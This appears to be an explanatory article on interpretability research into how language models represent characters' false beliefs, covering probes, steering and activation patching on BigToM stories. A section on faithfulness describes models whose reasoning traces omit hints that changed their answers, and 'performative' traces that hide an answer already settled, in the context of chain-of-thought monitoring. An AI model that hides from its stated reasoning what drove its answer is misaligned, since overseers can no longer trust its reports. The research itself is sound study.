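# What language models internally represent about others' beliefs, compared with what they write in their reasoning

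## What is being compared

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend, including when their beliefs are false. Psychologists have tested it since the 1980s with the false-belief task, a story in which something changes without a character's knowledge, followed by a question about what that character believes or will do. Researchers now give such stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) use the example of a barista called Noor. A customer asks her for a cappuccino with oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy with another task, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor does not see the swap, so she wrongly believes that the pitcher still contains oat milk.

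A second version of the story changes one sentence so that Noor sees her coworker make the swap. Zhu and colleagues follow each version with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and label it twice. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story's world. If Noor misses the swap, the statement is true according to her but false in fact. If she sees it, the statement is false both according to her and in fact. The labels differ only in the false-belief version, so a model that tracked the milk and ignored Noor would still get both labels right in the other version.

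A model that reads the story can carry an estimate of Noor's belief in two places. One is its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The other is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text that many current models write before their final answer. A decoded belief is one that researchers read out of the activations. A stated belief is one that the model writes, either in its trace or in reply to a direct question. Developers read traces to check what their models are doing. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

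### Reading and changing activations

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of processing steps called layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "pitcher" can pick up something from "oat" or "almond". A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare to a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. In symbols, the vector after layer n is

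h(n) = h(n−1) + F(h(n−1)),

where F is whatever that layer computes. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out, the prediction of the next token rests entirely on the last token's vector after the last layer. Anything in Noor's story that affects the answer has to reach that vector by some route, and for this reason researchers often take their readings at the last token.

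Researchers usually take a reading with a linear probe. They run the model on many stories, save its activations, and train the probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict a chosen label from those activations alone, without changing the model. For Noor's story, the label could be the protagonist label, and the probe would output a probability that the statement is true according to her. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to inferring whether a person believes a claim from a brain scan alone.

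Probes are deliberately kept simple and linear because a more flexible probe might compute Noor's belief itself from raw details of the story, and its success would then be little evidence about the model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, add a reason based on the architecture. Every component that reads the residual stream first applies a linear map to it, so whatever a linear probe can find is also available to the model's next step. But the model may not use that information. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap of probing, and it is a problem in practice as well as in logic. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), how well probes decoded a model's choice policy tracked what the model went on to do, but how well they decoded its belief did not. The probes alone left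 open whether the belief played any causal part in the predictions.

To test whether a direction in the activations influences the model's answer, researchers have to intervene while the model runs. Steering does this by adding a chosen direction to the activations. The vector h becomes h + αv, where v might be the direction along which a probe separates "true for Noor" from "false for Noor", and α sets how strongly it is added. If the model's answer changes from almond to oat, the direction has some influence on the answer.

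Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Noor's twin stories suit it well, because they differ in a single sentence. Suppose that a model gives the answer "oat" a probability of 0.9 when Noor misses the swap and 0.2 when she sees it. A researcher copies one attention head's activation from the first run into the second and looks at the answer again. The standard score is the share of the difference that the copied activation brings back:

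effect = (patched − sees) / (misses − sees).

If the patched run gives "oat" a probability of 0.55, the effect is 0.35 / 0.7, or 0.5. An effect near 1 would mean that patching this one activation reproduces almost all of the difference in probability between the run where Noor saw and the run where Noor did not.

### Three things called belief

Papers in this area use "belief" for at least three quantities, and results about one of them do not automatically hold for another.

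An attributed belief is the model's estimate of what another agent, such as a story character or an opponent, believes or holds privately. In the false-belief story, the correct attributed belief is that the pitcher contains oat milk. The model may also represent that the pitcher actually contains almond milk, which Zhu and colleagues treat as the model's own belief.

An answer belief is the model's current leaning towards one final answer to a question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) study answer beliefs in *Reasoning Theater*, using multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge that involve no character whose beliefs the model has to infer. They train probes to predict, from partway through a reasoning trace, which option the model will eventually choose. They call a trace performative when the model is already strongly confident but goes on writing without disclosing it.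 For comparison, they use a chain-of-thought monitor, a second language model that reads the trace so far and judges whether the first has settled on an answer. An answer belief can differ from an attributed belief, as Noor's story shows. If the question is what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, both should be "oat". If the question is what is actually in the pitcher, the answer belief should be "almond" while the attributed belief remains "oat".

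The remaining sense comes from game theory, where a belief is a probability distribution over hidden variables that a player needs in order to choose well. Sobotka and colleagues apply it to poker hands, secret words and opponents' strategies. A model playing cards might put 60% on its opponent holding a high card and 40% on a low one. Some of these estimates closely resemble attributed beliefs, since they concern what another player privately holds. Others are not about anyone's mind. For example, one of the hidden quantities in the study is a game's equilibrium, which follows from the payoffs.

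Philosophers would hesitate most over the game-theoretic sense of "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coheres with the model's other representations of truth, works uniformly across subject matters, and is used by the model in deciding what to output. Sobotka and colleagues take accuracy as their main criterion, because a game supplies a true value to check against, and they say their definition does not assume that the model uses the representation. If a probe could perfectly decode an opponent's card from the model, but the model ignored that information when betting, the representation would still be an internal belief in their terms. They acknowledge that this need not match what philosophers of mind mean by the word.

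The word "belief" is less doubtful for the answer belief, but a probe trained on the model's eventual choice detects a disposition to write "C", which is not quite the same as taking C to be true. The word fits the attributed belief because Noor is the believer, though it remains open whether the model believes anything about her.

Some philosophers would say that a language model doesn't really know anything. One common argument for this view is that the model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument relies on inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth in many domains.

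Those who allow the question are mainly divided over whether to look inside the model or at its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a representational view, on which having an explicit representation is necessary and sufficient for belief, and an interpretationist view, on which it is not necessary and a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test the interpretationist view without access to activations. They gave models 16 differently worded requests about the same uncertain fact, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly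 capable models, but did markedly worse for weaker ones. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes and steering to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to models' internal representations, and found strong accuracy in large models but only moderate coherence.

Researchers can compare activations with text before this dispute is settled. They need one estimate of Noor's belief decoded from the model's activations, another written in its reasoning, and a way to find out how each affects the answer.

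### Agreement and faithfulness

With Noor's false-belief story and two kinds of milk, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Stated belief: oat | Stated belief: almond |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded belief: oat** | They agree, and both are right about Noor | They disagree; only the activations are right |
| **Decoded belief: almond** | They disagree; only the text is right | They agree, and both are wrong about Noor |

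Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what caused the model's answer. The table contains no information about causes, so the two cells of disagreement don't show that the model's reasoning is unfaithful. Definitions vary on what "reflects" requires. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether the stated reasoning caused the output, while Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asks whether the model accurately states the factors that influenced it. A trace that correctly reports a decision the model had already made would meet Young's definition but not the stricter one used by Van Duijn and colleagues.

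In the lower left cell, a researcher applies the probe at the end of the story, before the model has written anything, and decodes "almond". The model then writes that Noor was busy, did not see the swap and must still think the pitcher holds oat milk, and it answers "oat". If deleting those sentences would change the answer to "almond", the answer depended on them, and the trace is faithful even though it disagrees with the earlier probe reading. This is a realistic possibility, since Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shift meaningfully during reasoning. The trace may also be faithful in the upper right cell, because the activations may contain a correct estimate of Noor's belief that the model never uses, while both the text and the answer follow from a mistaken one. In either cell, the probe may instead have misread the activations.

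Agreement between the probe, the trace and the answer is no more reliable as evidence of what caused the answer. Suppose that the probe decodes "oat", the trace names oat milk and the model answers "oat". In the wording that Zhu and colleagues print, "oat milk" occurs three times and "almond milk" once, so a model that favoured the more frequent phrase could answer correctly without using its estimate of Noor's belief or its own reasoning. The twin story would expose this shortcut, because favouring the more frequent phrase gives the wrong answer there. Other shortcuts are harder to exclude. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that give false-belief answers to true-belief stories, apparently because the stories look like the classic test. A model with that habit would do well on every false-belief item, and its activations and its text might match on all of them.

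Nobody can list all the causes of a model's answer, so the usual behavioural test of faithfulness adds a known one. The experimenter asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards a particular option, and keeps the cases in which the hint changed the answer. A faithful trace should acknowledge the hint in those cases. With Noor, the hint might be a remark from the user that the answer is probably "almond". If the model switches from "oat" to "almond" and justifies the switch purely from the story, its trace has left out the cause of the switch. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and information hidden in metadata. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. These figures depend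 a good deal on how the traces are classified, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also concerns the model's own answer and a cause that the experimenter chose, so it gives no direct evidence on whether a trace reports the model's estimate of another agent's belief.

This requires evidence on three questions about Noor and characters like her: whether the model's activations encode an estimate of what the character believes, whether that estimate agrees with what the model writes about the character, and whether the writing changes when researchers change the estimate.

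## What probes decode about another agent's belief

The two main probing studies of attributed beliefs use BigToM, a collection of short stories. Gandhi and colleagues created it in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in 200 causal templates, and Noor's story comes from it. In each template, a protagonist wants something and has a reason to believe something, and then an event changes the situation. A final sentence states whether the protagonist perceives the event.

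### The probing recipe

Zhu and colleagues turned these stories into a probing experiment in four steps.

1. They pair each version of a story with each of two statements, which makes four prompts for Noor, and add no question or instruction.
2. They run the model on each prompt and record the output of every attention head in every layer at the last token. For one head, the record is a vector x of D numbers.
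3. For each head separately, they fit one logistic regression to the protagonist label and another to the oracle label.
4. They measure how often each probe predicts the right label on held-out prompts.

The logistic regression is

ŷ = σ(x · w + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weighted sum x · w + b can be any number. The function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that ŷ can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy over the N training prompts,

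L = −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)],

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The weights w also define a direction in the head's activation space, and Zhu and colleagues later steered the model along directions found in this way.

A second kind of probe predicts both labels at once. It sorts each prompt into one of four classes: true for Noor and in fact, true for Noor only, true in fact only, or false on both counts. The equation becomes

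ŷ = softmax(xW + b),

where W has one column of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the four resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Why the protagonist label is a hard target

Noor's four prompts carry the following labels.

| Version | Statement | True in fact (oracle label) | Noor saw the swap | True for Noor (protagonist label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Almond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
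| Sees | Oat | No | Yes | No |
| Misses | Almond | Yes | No | No |
| Misses | Oat | No | No | Yes |

The protagonist label is "yes" exactly when the two columns before it agree. When the four prompts are equally common, neither column alone predicts the label, because Noor believes half of the true statements and half of the statements in prompts where she saw the swap. A probe with access to only one of the two facts can therefore do no better than chance.

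A linear probe with access to both facts can still fail, if the activations hold them separately. Let o be 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, and let s be 1 when Noor saw the swap and 0 when she missed it. The probe computes a·o + c·s + b and predicts "yes" when the result is positive. To get all four prompts right, it needs

- a + c + b > 0 (true, saw)
- b > 0 (false, missed)
- a + b < 0 (true, missed)
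- c + b < 0 (false, saw).

Adding the first two lines gives a + c + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives a + c + 2b < 0. No weights satisfy both, so the probe gets at least one prompt in four wrong, which limits its accuracy to 75%. In practice it would probably do worse, because on a perfectly balanced set the best-fitting logistic regression has all its weights at zero. If a linear probe clearly beats 75% on new stories, the activations must already contain some combination of the two facts.

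The model might not use that combination. Suppose one neuron is active only when the statement is true and Noor saw the swap, and another only when the statement is false and she missed it. Adding their outputs gives the protagonist label. A wide layer applies thousands of nonlinear functions to its input, and some may respond to such mixtures even if nothing later in the model depends on them. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also warns that the probe itself could fit irrelevant patterns, because by the paper's count it has up to 16,385 adjustable parameters on the largest model studied.

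The model may also be combining cruder facts than truth and perception. In most of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, something goes wrong: a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, a bunch of flowers wilts, a projector loses power. The true statement therefore usually describes a bad outcome, and the false-belief version of the story usually ends with a sentence containing "does not". A model that combined whether the statement describes a bad outcome with whether the story contains the word "not" would produce the protagonist label on many of these stories without representing anyone's belief.

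The four-class probe does not face the same obstacle. Each of its classes corresponds to one row of the table, and it computes a separate score for each class, so it can score the correct class highest for every row even when the activations hold the two facts along separate directions. High accuracy on the four-class task is therefore weaker evidence that the model has worked out what Noor believes.

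### Results in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B

Zhu and colleagues first applied this method to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. Probes could decode the oracle label from many attention heads in all but the earliest layers. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on the validation set. When the researchers retrained the probes on 100 random splits of the data, the average accuracies for the protagonist label were slightly lower.

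| Label | Chance | Best head | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Protagonist | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both (four classes) | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

The last column shows that the best head's probe had not merely picked up the oracle label. The two labels are always opposite in false-belief stories, so a probe that had done so would score close to 0% on the protagonist label there, but the best head scored 76.2%.

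The margin over separately stored facts is small, though. The ten best heads for the protagonist label are all in layer 10, with average accuracies between 76.5% and 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues found all ten significantly above a 75% baseline after correcting for multiple comparisons. They don't explain why they chose 75%, but it happens to equal the ceiling derived above. Their 95% confidence interval for the best head runs from 77.4% to 79.2%. Since all 100 splits use the same stories, that interval mostly reflects variation in how the stories were split and could understate how much accuracy would vary on new stories.

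Even at this level, the activations tracked the protagonist's belief better than the model's answers did. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B directly what the character believed, it chose correctly in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief ones. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on correctly labeled examples, while the model was given none. Still, it shows that a probe can often recover the right belief from a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly.

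In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a model of similar size, probes also decoded the oracle label from far more heads than the protagonist label. The same was true on ToMi, an older benchmark with much terser stories. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. In Mistral-7B, heads whose probes did well on BigToM's four-class task tended to have probes that did well on ToMi's, with a correlation of 0.86, though the two sets of probes found only moderately similar directions. This correlation would be surprising if the probes had picked up only quirks of BigToM's phrasing.

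Zhu and colleagues also computed gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input token would shift the activations along the probe's direction. The gradients were largest for the protagonist's desire and first action, the event, and the sentence about whether she perceived it. A reader would need these parts of the story to infer her belief. However, a cruder rule based on spoiled objects and the word "not" would use some of the same words, so the gradients do not exclude it.

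When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, overall accuracy rose. They take this as a sign that the activations also hold belief information in more complex forms. But such a probe is flexible enough to work out some of the belief itself by combining other information in the activations.

### Size, fine-tuning and control tasks

Zhu and colleagues' two models were close in size, and both had been fine-tuned, which is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Bortoletto and colleagues probed 12 models, using the residual stream after each layer instead of the individual heads. Six were Meta's Llama-2 models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a fine-tuned "chat" version. The other six were from Pythia, a research series with open training data. Five of these were base models from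 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and one was a fine-tuned model with 6.9 billion.

The prompts they print also use a slightly different statement, "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", whereas Zhu and colleagues' example leaves out "Noor believes". With the longer wording, the protagonist label records whether the whole sentence is true. A probe could then succeed by detecting a general signal of truth, though the model would still have to infer Noor's belief to produce that signal.

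Probes decoded the oracle label accurately from every model. Accuracy approached 100% within the first layers and reached 95% even for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. A model that small is unlikely to follow the plot of these stories reliably, so the result makes it more plausible that cues such as spoiled objects explain much of the oracle accuracy.

Probe accuracy on the protagonist's belief emerged only in the intermediate layers and depended heavily on the model. Llama-2-13B reached around 80%, while the similarly sized Pythia-12B reached only about 60%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since Llama-2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia models on 300 billion. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by up to 29% for Llama-2-7B and 26% for Pythia-6.9B. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B outperformed the 13B base model, and the fine-tuned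 Pythia-6.9B matched Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning made little difference at 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also fitted curves to each model's best accuracy against its size. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size for the base models and linearly with size for the Llama-2 chat models. Each Llama-2 curve is fitted to only three points, which are enough to support the claim that bigger models do better but are weak evidence for the shape of the relationship.

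In the early layers, protagonist probes scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and when they cut training for one model's probes from 1,000 iterations to fewer than ten, the early-layer probes returned to chance. They found the same problem when they reproduced Zhu and colleagues' results, and they report that the earlier study's code replaced every accuracy below 50% with 50%. Overfitting may push accuracy below chance because two of Noor's prompts that differ in one respect, either the statement or whether she saw the swap, always have opposite protagonist labels. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised wording will tend to give the test prompt the training prompt's label, which is wrong.

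Probing studies often include a control task on which a sound probe should fail. Following a design by Hewitt and Liang, Bortoletto and colleagues randomly shuffled the protagonist labels and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to chance for all models. The Llama-2 probes were therefore selective, meaning they did well on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones. Pythia's accuracy on the real labels was too low to differ much from chance.

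The shuffled-label control is easier to pass than it appears. Shuffled labels have no connection to the text, so even a very flexible probe should score about 50% on held-out stories. Chance performance does rule out some mistakes, such as leakage of test labels into training. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to shortcuts as well as to beliefs, so the result doesn't show which of the two the probe relies on when trained with real labels. A more informative control would keep the real labels and change the stories, for instance by making half of the events improve the situation.

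The second control addresses the size of the probe more directly. Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most from prompt to prompt. These probes generally recovered most of the original accuracy from far fewer dimensions than the 4,096 to 8,192 of the full Llama-2 activations. Probes trained on shuffled labels again performed at chance with 100 and with 1,000 components. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the belief information lies in a low-dimensional part of the activation space. The accuracy is therefore less likely to come from a faint, accidental mixture of facts, which would probably not show up among the directions of greatest variation. Neither control tests whether the model uses the information.

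### Sensitivity to wording

If a model has a stable representation of what Noor believes, small changes to the prompt should not alter that representation much. Bortoletto and colleagues tested this with four prompt changes.

| Variation | Change to the prompt | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed", after the relevant one | Lower in all models |
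| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | No improvement; generally lower |
| Initial belief | A sentence in the story giving Noor's belief before the swap | Higher |

The researchers expected specifying the time to help. When Noor sees the swap, "oat milk" matches her belief at the start of the story but not at the end, so the original prompt is slightly ambiguous. Removing the ambiguity did not raise accuracy, which suggests that it had caused few of the errors.

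In the misleading variation, the researchers read activations at the last token of a sentence about a water valve, while the label still refers to Noor's milk. Part of the drop in accuracy may mean only that the model no longer carries its estimate of Noor's belief to that position. The oracle results limit how much this can explain, because oracle accuracy also depends on carrying information past the water valve, and it fell only to around 95%. Oracle accuracy stayed high in the other variations too, so the brittleness is specific to what the character believes.

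*Agentic Large Language Models* connects this finding to theory-of-mind tests, where language models' good scores often collapse after minor changes to the story. On this reading, the models' internal representations are fragile as well as their answers. The gain from stating Noor's initial belief fits this view, since the reminder would help little if the model's estimate were already robust.

### Video models and newer language models

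*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to two models that accept video as well as text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Its dataset, GridToM, shows two agents moving between three rooms on a small grid. An agent that closes a door can no longer see what happens on the other side. Probes decoded the protagonist's belief from many heads between the middle layers and the last, a much wider spread than in Mistral-7B. The researchers suggest that the information reaches the final layers easily because the grid world is simple. The labels also differ, because a prompt counts as correct only if it combines the right agent's perspective with the right conclusion about its belief. A probe may therefore succeed partly by detecting a mismatched perspective. The study extends the finding to video but does not strictly replicate the text result.

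Studies of more recent language models mostly probe for something other than false beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) probes Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the participants' beliefs, desires and intentions in negotiation and persuasion tasks. The information was concentrated in the early layers. In the negotiation task, probe accuracy for desires peaked at about 37% in layer 2 and stayed high until layer 6. For the persuader in Llama-3, accuracy peaked at layer 2 for beliefs, layer 4 for desires and layer 6 for intentions. Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. both found the protagonist's belief in the middle layers instead. This may be because the tasks differ. Negotiators often state their wishes, whereas a model has to combine several sentences to work out that a character is mistaken. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) tested Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 BigToM scenarios, but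 its probes detect 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning or perceiving an emotion, rather than the content of a character's belief.

Other recent studies examine models' internals with different methods. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that discovers mechanisms in other models, reports separate attention heads for two kinds of belief, one of which is the belief a prompt attributes to a speaker. These heads emerged gradually during training, which suggests that models acquire the mechanism in pretraining, the initial phase of next-token prediction. Llama-2-13B's accuracy of around 80% without fine-tuning also suggests this. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) studies beliefs about beliefs in the larger Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, using blocked attention and activation patching instead of probes.

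The direct evidence from false-belief probes on text comes from Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-2 and Pythia, which were all first released in 2023 and were not trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers took every reading at the end of a prompt they had written, before the model generated any tokens. A reasoning trace would put hundreds or thousands of the model's own tokens between the story and the point of reading. Ten random tokens were enough to lower accuracy, so a probe fitted to stories alone would need new validation before being relied on partway through a trace.

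## How a model works out what a character believes

Probes can find information about Noor's belief in the model's activations, but they don't show whether the model uses it. Activation patching can show this by copying an activation from another run into the current one. If the answer changes, the copied activation carries something that the answer depends on.

It is harder to say what that something is, because a single vector holds many kinds of information at once. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025, published at ICLR 2026) proposed an algorithm that a model might follow and worked out which answer each patch should produce if the model did follow it. The most informative patches are those for which the algorithm predicts an answer that neither run would give on its own.

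### One patch on a two-character story

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt ends with a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, followed by "Answer:". The correct reply is "coffee".

A second story reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The question stays the same, but the correct reply is now "tea". The researcher saves the vector at the final colon of this second run and copies it into the same place in the first run, one layer at a time.

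In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the result depends on which layer is patched. When Prakash and colleagues patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 story pairs they tried, so by then the vector contains the drink itself. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". The second story never mentions beer, so the copied vector cannot have supplied the word. It must have carried something like "the first drink mentioned", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first.

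There are two reasons to doubt that the patch merely damaged the link to coffee and left the model to answer beer by default, as the only other drink in the story. The prompt also allows the answer "unknown", which a damaged link could just as easily produce. And in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, where damaging the link to one drink would still leave two others as possible answers.

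### Ordering identifiers and lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues call the underlying pattern a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half pinned to the coat and the other kept by the owner to reclaim it. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, moves to a later token, where the model uses it to find the address and retrieve the payload.

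Attention heads match the two halves. For a later token t and an earlier token s, a head computes

weight(t → s) ∝ exp(q · k / √d), where q = W_Q h_t and k = W_K h_s.

Here h_t and h_s are the vectors for tokens t and s, W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training, and d is the length of q and k. When a pointer in h_t matches an address in h_s, q · k is large, so most of the weight goes to token s. The head then copies the payload from s to t in proportion to that weight.

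For the question about Carla's cup, the steps are as follows.

1. **Ordering identifiers.** The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first; Carla, the cup and coffee are second. In layers 20 to 34, these marks sit at the tokens for the characters and objects.
2. **Binding.** The model copies the identifiers of the character and object to the token for the drink. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink".
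3. **Binding lookback.** The question names Carla and the cup, and their identifiers reach the final colon by layer 34 as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
4. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer in its own right. Between layers 52 and 56 it leads back to the same token, and this time the head retrieves the word "coffee".

Separate patching experiments support the earlier steps. To test the binding, the researchers swapped the two sentences of a story, kept the names and drinks the same, and used the swapped run to give each drink the other's ordering identifiers. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when they patched layers 33 to 38.

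Another test patches the identifiers at their source, the characters and objects. The address and the pointer should then both change and still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the researchers also hold the drink tokens fixed, only the pointer changes, and the answer should flip. Both predictions held. The first result is especially useful evidence, because a patch that simply disrupted the model would probably have changed the answer in both cases.

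### When one character can see another

In the story so far, Bob has no information about Carla's cup, so if the prompt asks what he believes it contains, the correct answer is "unknown". A second version of the task adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that she cannot observe his. The correct answer about Bob then becomes "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a mechanism they call a visibility lookback. In their account, the model forms an identifier at the sentence describing who can see whom. It keeps one copy there as an address and carries another to the question as a pointer, then matches the two to retrieve information about the observed character. They tested this by copying activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which he cannot, and checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of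 the drink.

| Tokens patched | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer only | After 31 |
| Both together | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. A lookback would produce this result, because changing only half of the ticket leaves the halves unmatched. It is less certain what the payload is. When the researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier ones, the effect weakened in a way that suggests the payload is Carla's ordering identifier. That would let the model find the drink Carla poured when asked about Bob. But the researchers note that stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

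### The stories and models behind the result

The stories come from CausalToM, which Prakash and colleagues built from four templates with 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 drinks or other states. They needed stories in which they could change one element and leave the rest coherent, so the stories are simple. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. Nobody refills a container, so a character's belief is either correct or absent.

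They therefore repeated part of the analysis with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, the collection that contains Noor's story. In one test, the correct answer to a story about milk was "almond milk", the second option mentioned. They copied in the final vector from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first option mentioned. When they patched between layers 33 and 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first option in the milk story. When they patched after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". They also swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief stories at the sentence about what the character perceived. The model's answer switched to the other option, in much the same pattern as for Bob and Carla, so the sentence about perception also affects the answer in stories with real false beliefs.

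Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary. They also found that the model encodes the same kind of identifier along quite different directions in activation space for the two story sets. A probe trained on one set could therefore fail on the other even though the model uses the same mechanism for both.

The researchers studied the mechanism only in models that do the task well, and only on stories that those models answered correctly. They chose Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct because each exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without these sentences and 92% with them. Llama-2-13B, one of the models that Bortoletto and colleagues probed, scored 33% and 12%. The patching results may therefore not apply to the models that produced most of the probing evidence. Even the three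 chosen models could not consistently solve the visibility version with three characters.

### When an attributed belief exists

A model processes a story before it receives the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it therefore stores labelled pieces of information that could help with many questions. For Carla, these pieces come close to a belief even before the question, because the vector at "coffee" links the drink to her and her cup. But Bob's belief about that cup depends on who poured the coffee and who could see whom, and the patches suggest that the model combines these facts only at the question's tokens. Before then, there may be no complete representation of Bob's belief for a probe to find.

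The alternative is that a model updates its whole picture of the story after every change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) calls this the Global State Update hypothesis and compares it to mental simulation in human readers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it with objects in boxes. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes some changes, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in that phrase reached nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

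Tang and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep a running record of all the boxes, but gathers the information it needs once the query is clear. Their probes did no better at the full stop after the last change, where a finished record might have appeared. The accuracies are not strictly comparable, because choosing among eight options is harder than choosing between two, and a record could exist in a form that linear probes cannot find. The study is also about the contents of boxes, not characters' beliefs. Still, a model that doesn't track where every object is seems unlikely to track where every character thinks each object is.

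Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied the same question in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using prompts that state a belief outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched the activation at the colour word for a small set of directions that controls the answer. In models from three families, directions found with questions about Anna's belief were 87% to 95% as effective on questions about reality. So the part of the activation that determines the answer at this position contains a colour but doesn't indicate whether that colour is believed or real.

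The model distinguishes between belief and reality at the end of the question. The researchers took another set of directions from a context about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, and copied them into the last token of a question that the model would otherwise answer with the real colour. In every case, the answer changed to the colour Anna believed, not the colour in the copied context. When they removed these directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. The evidence comes from short, formulaic prompts and models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but it is consistent with the lookback account, in which an important step happens only when the model reaches the question.

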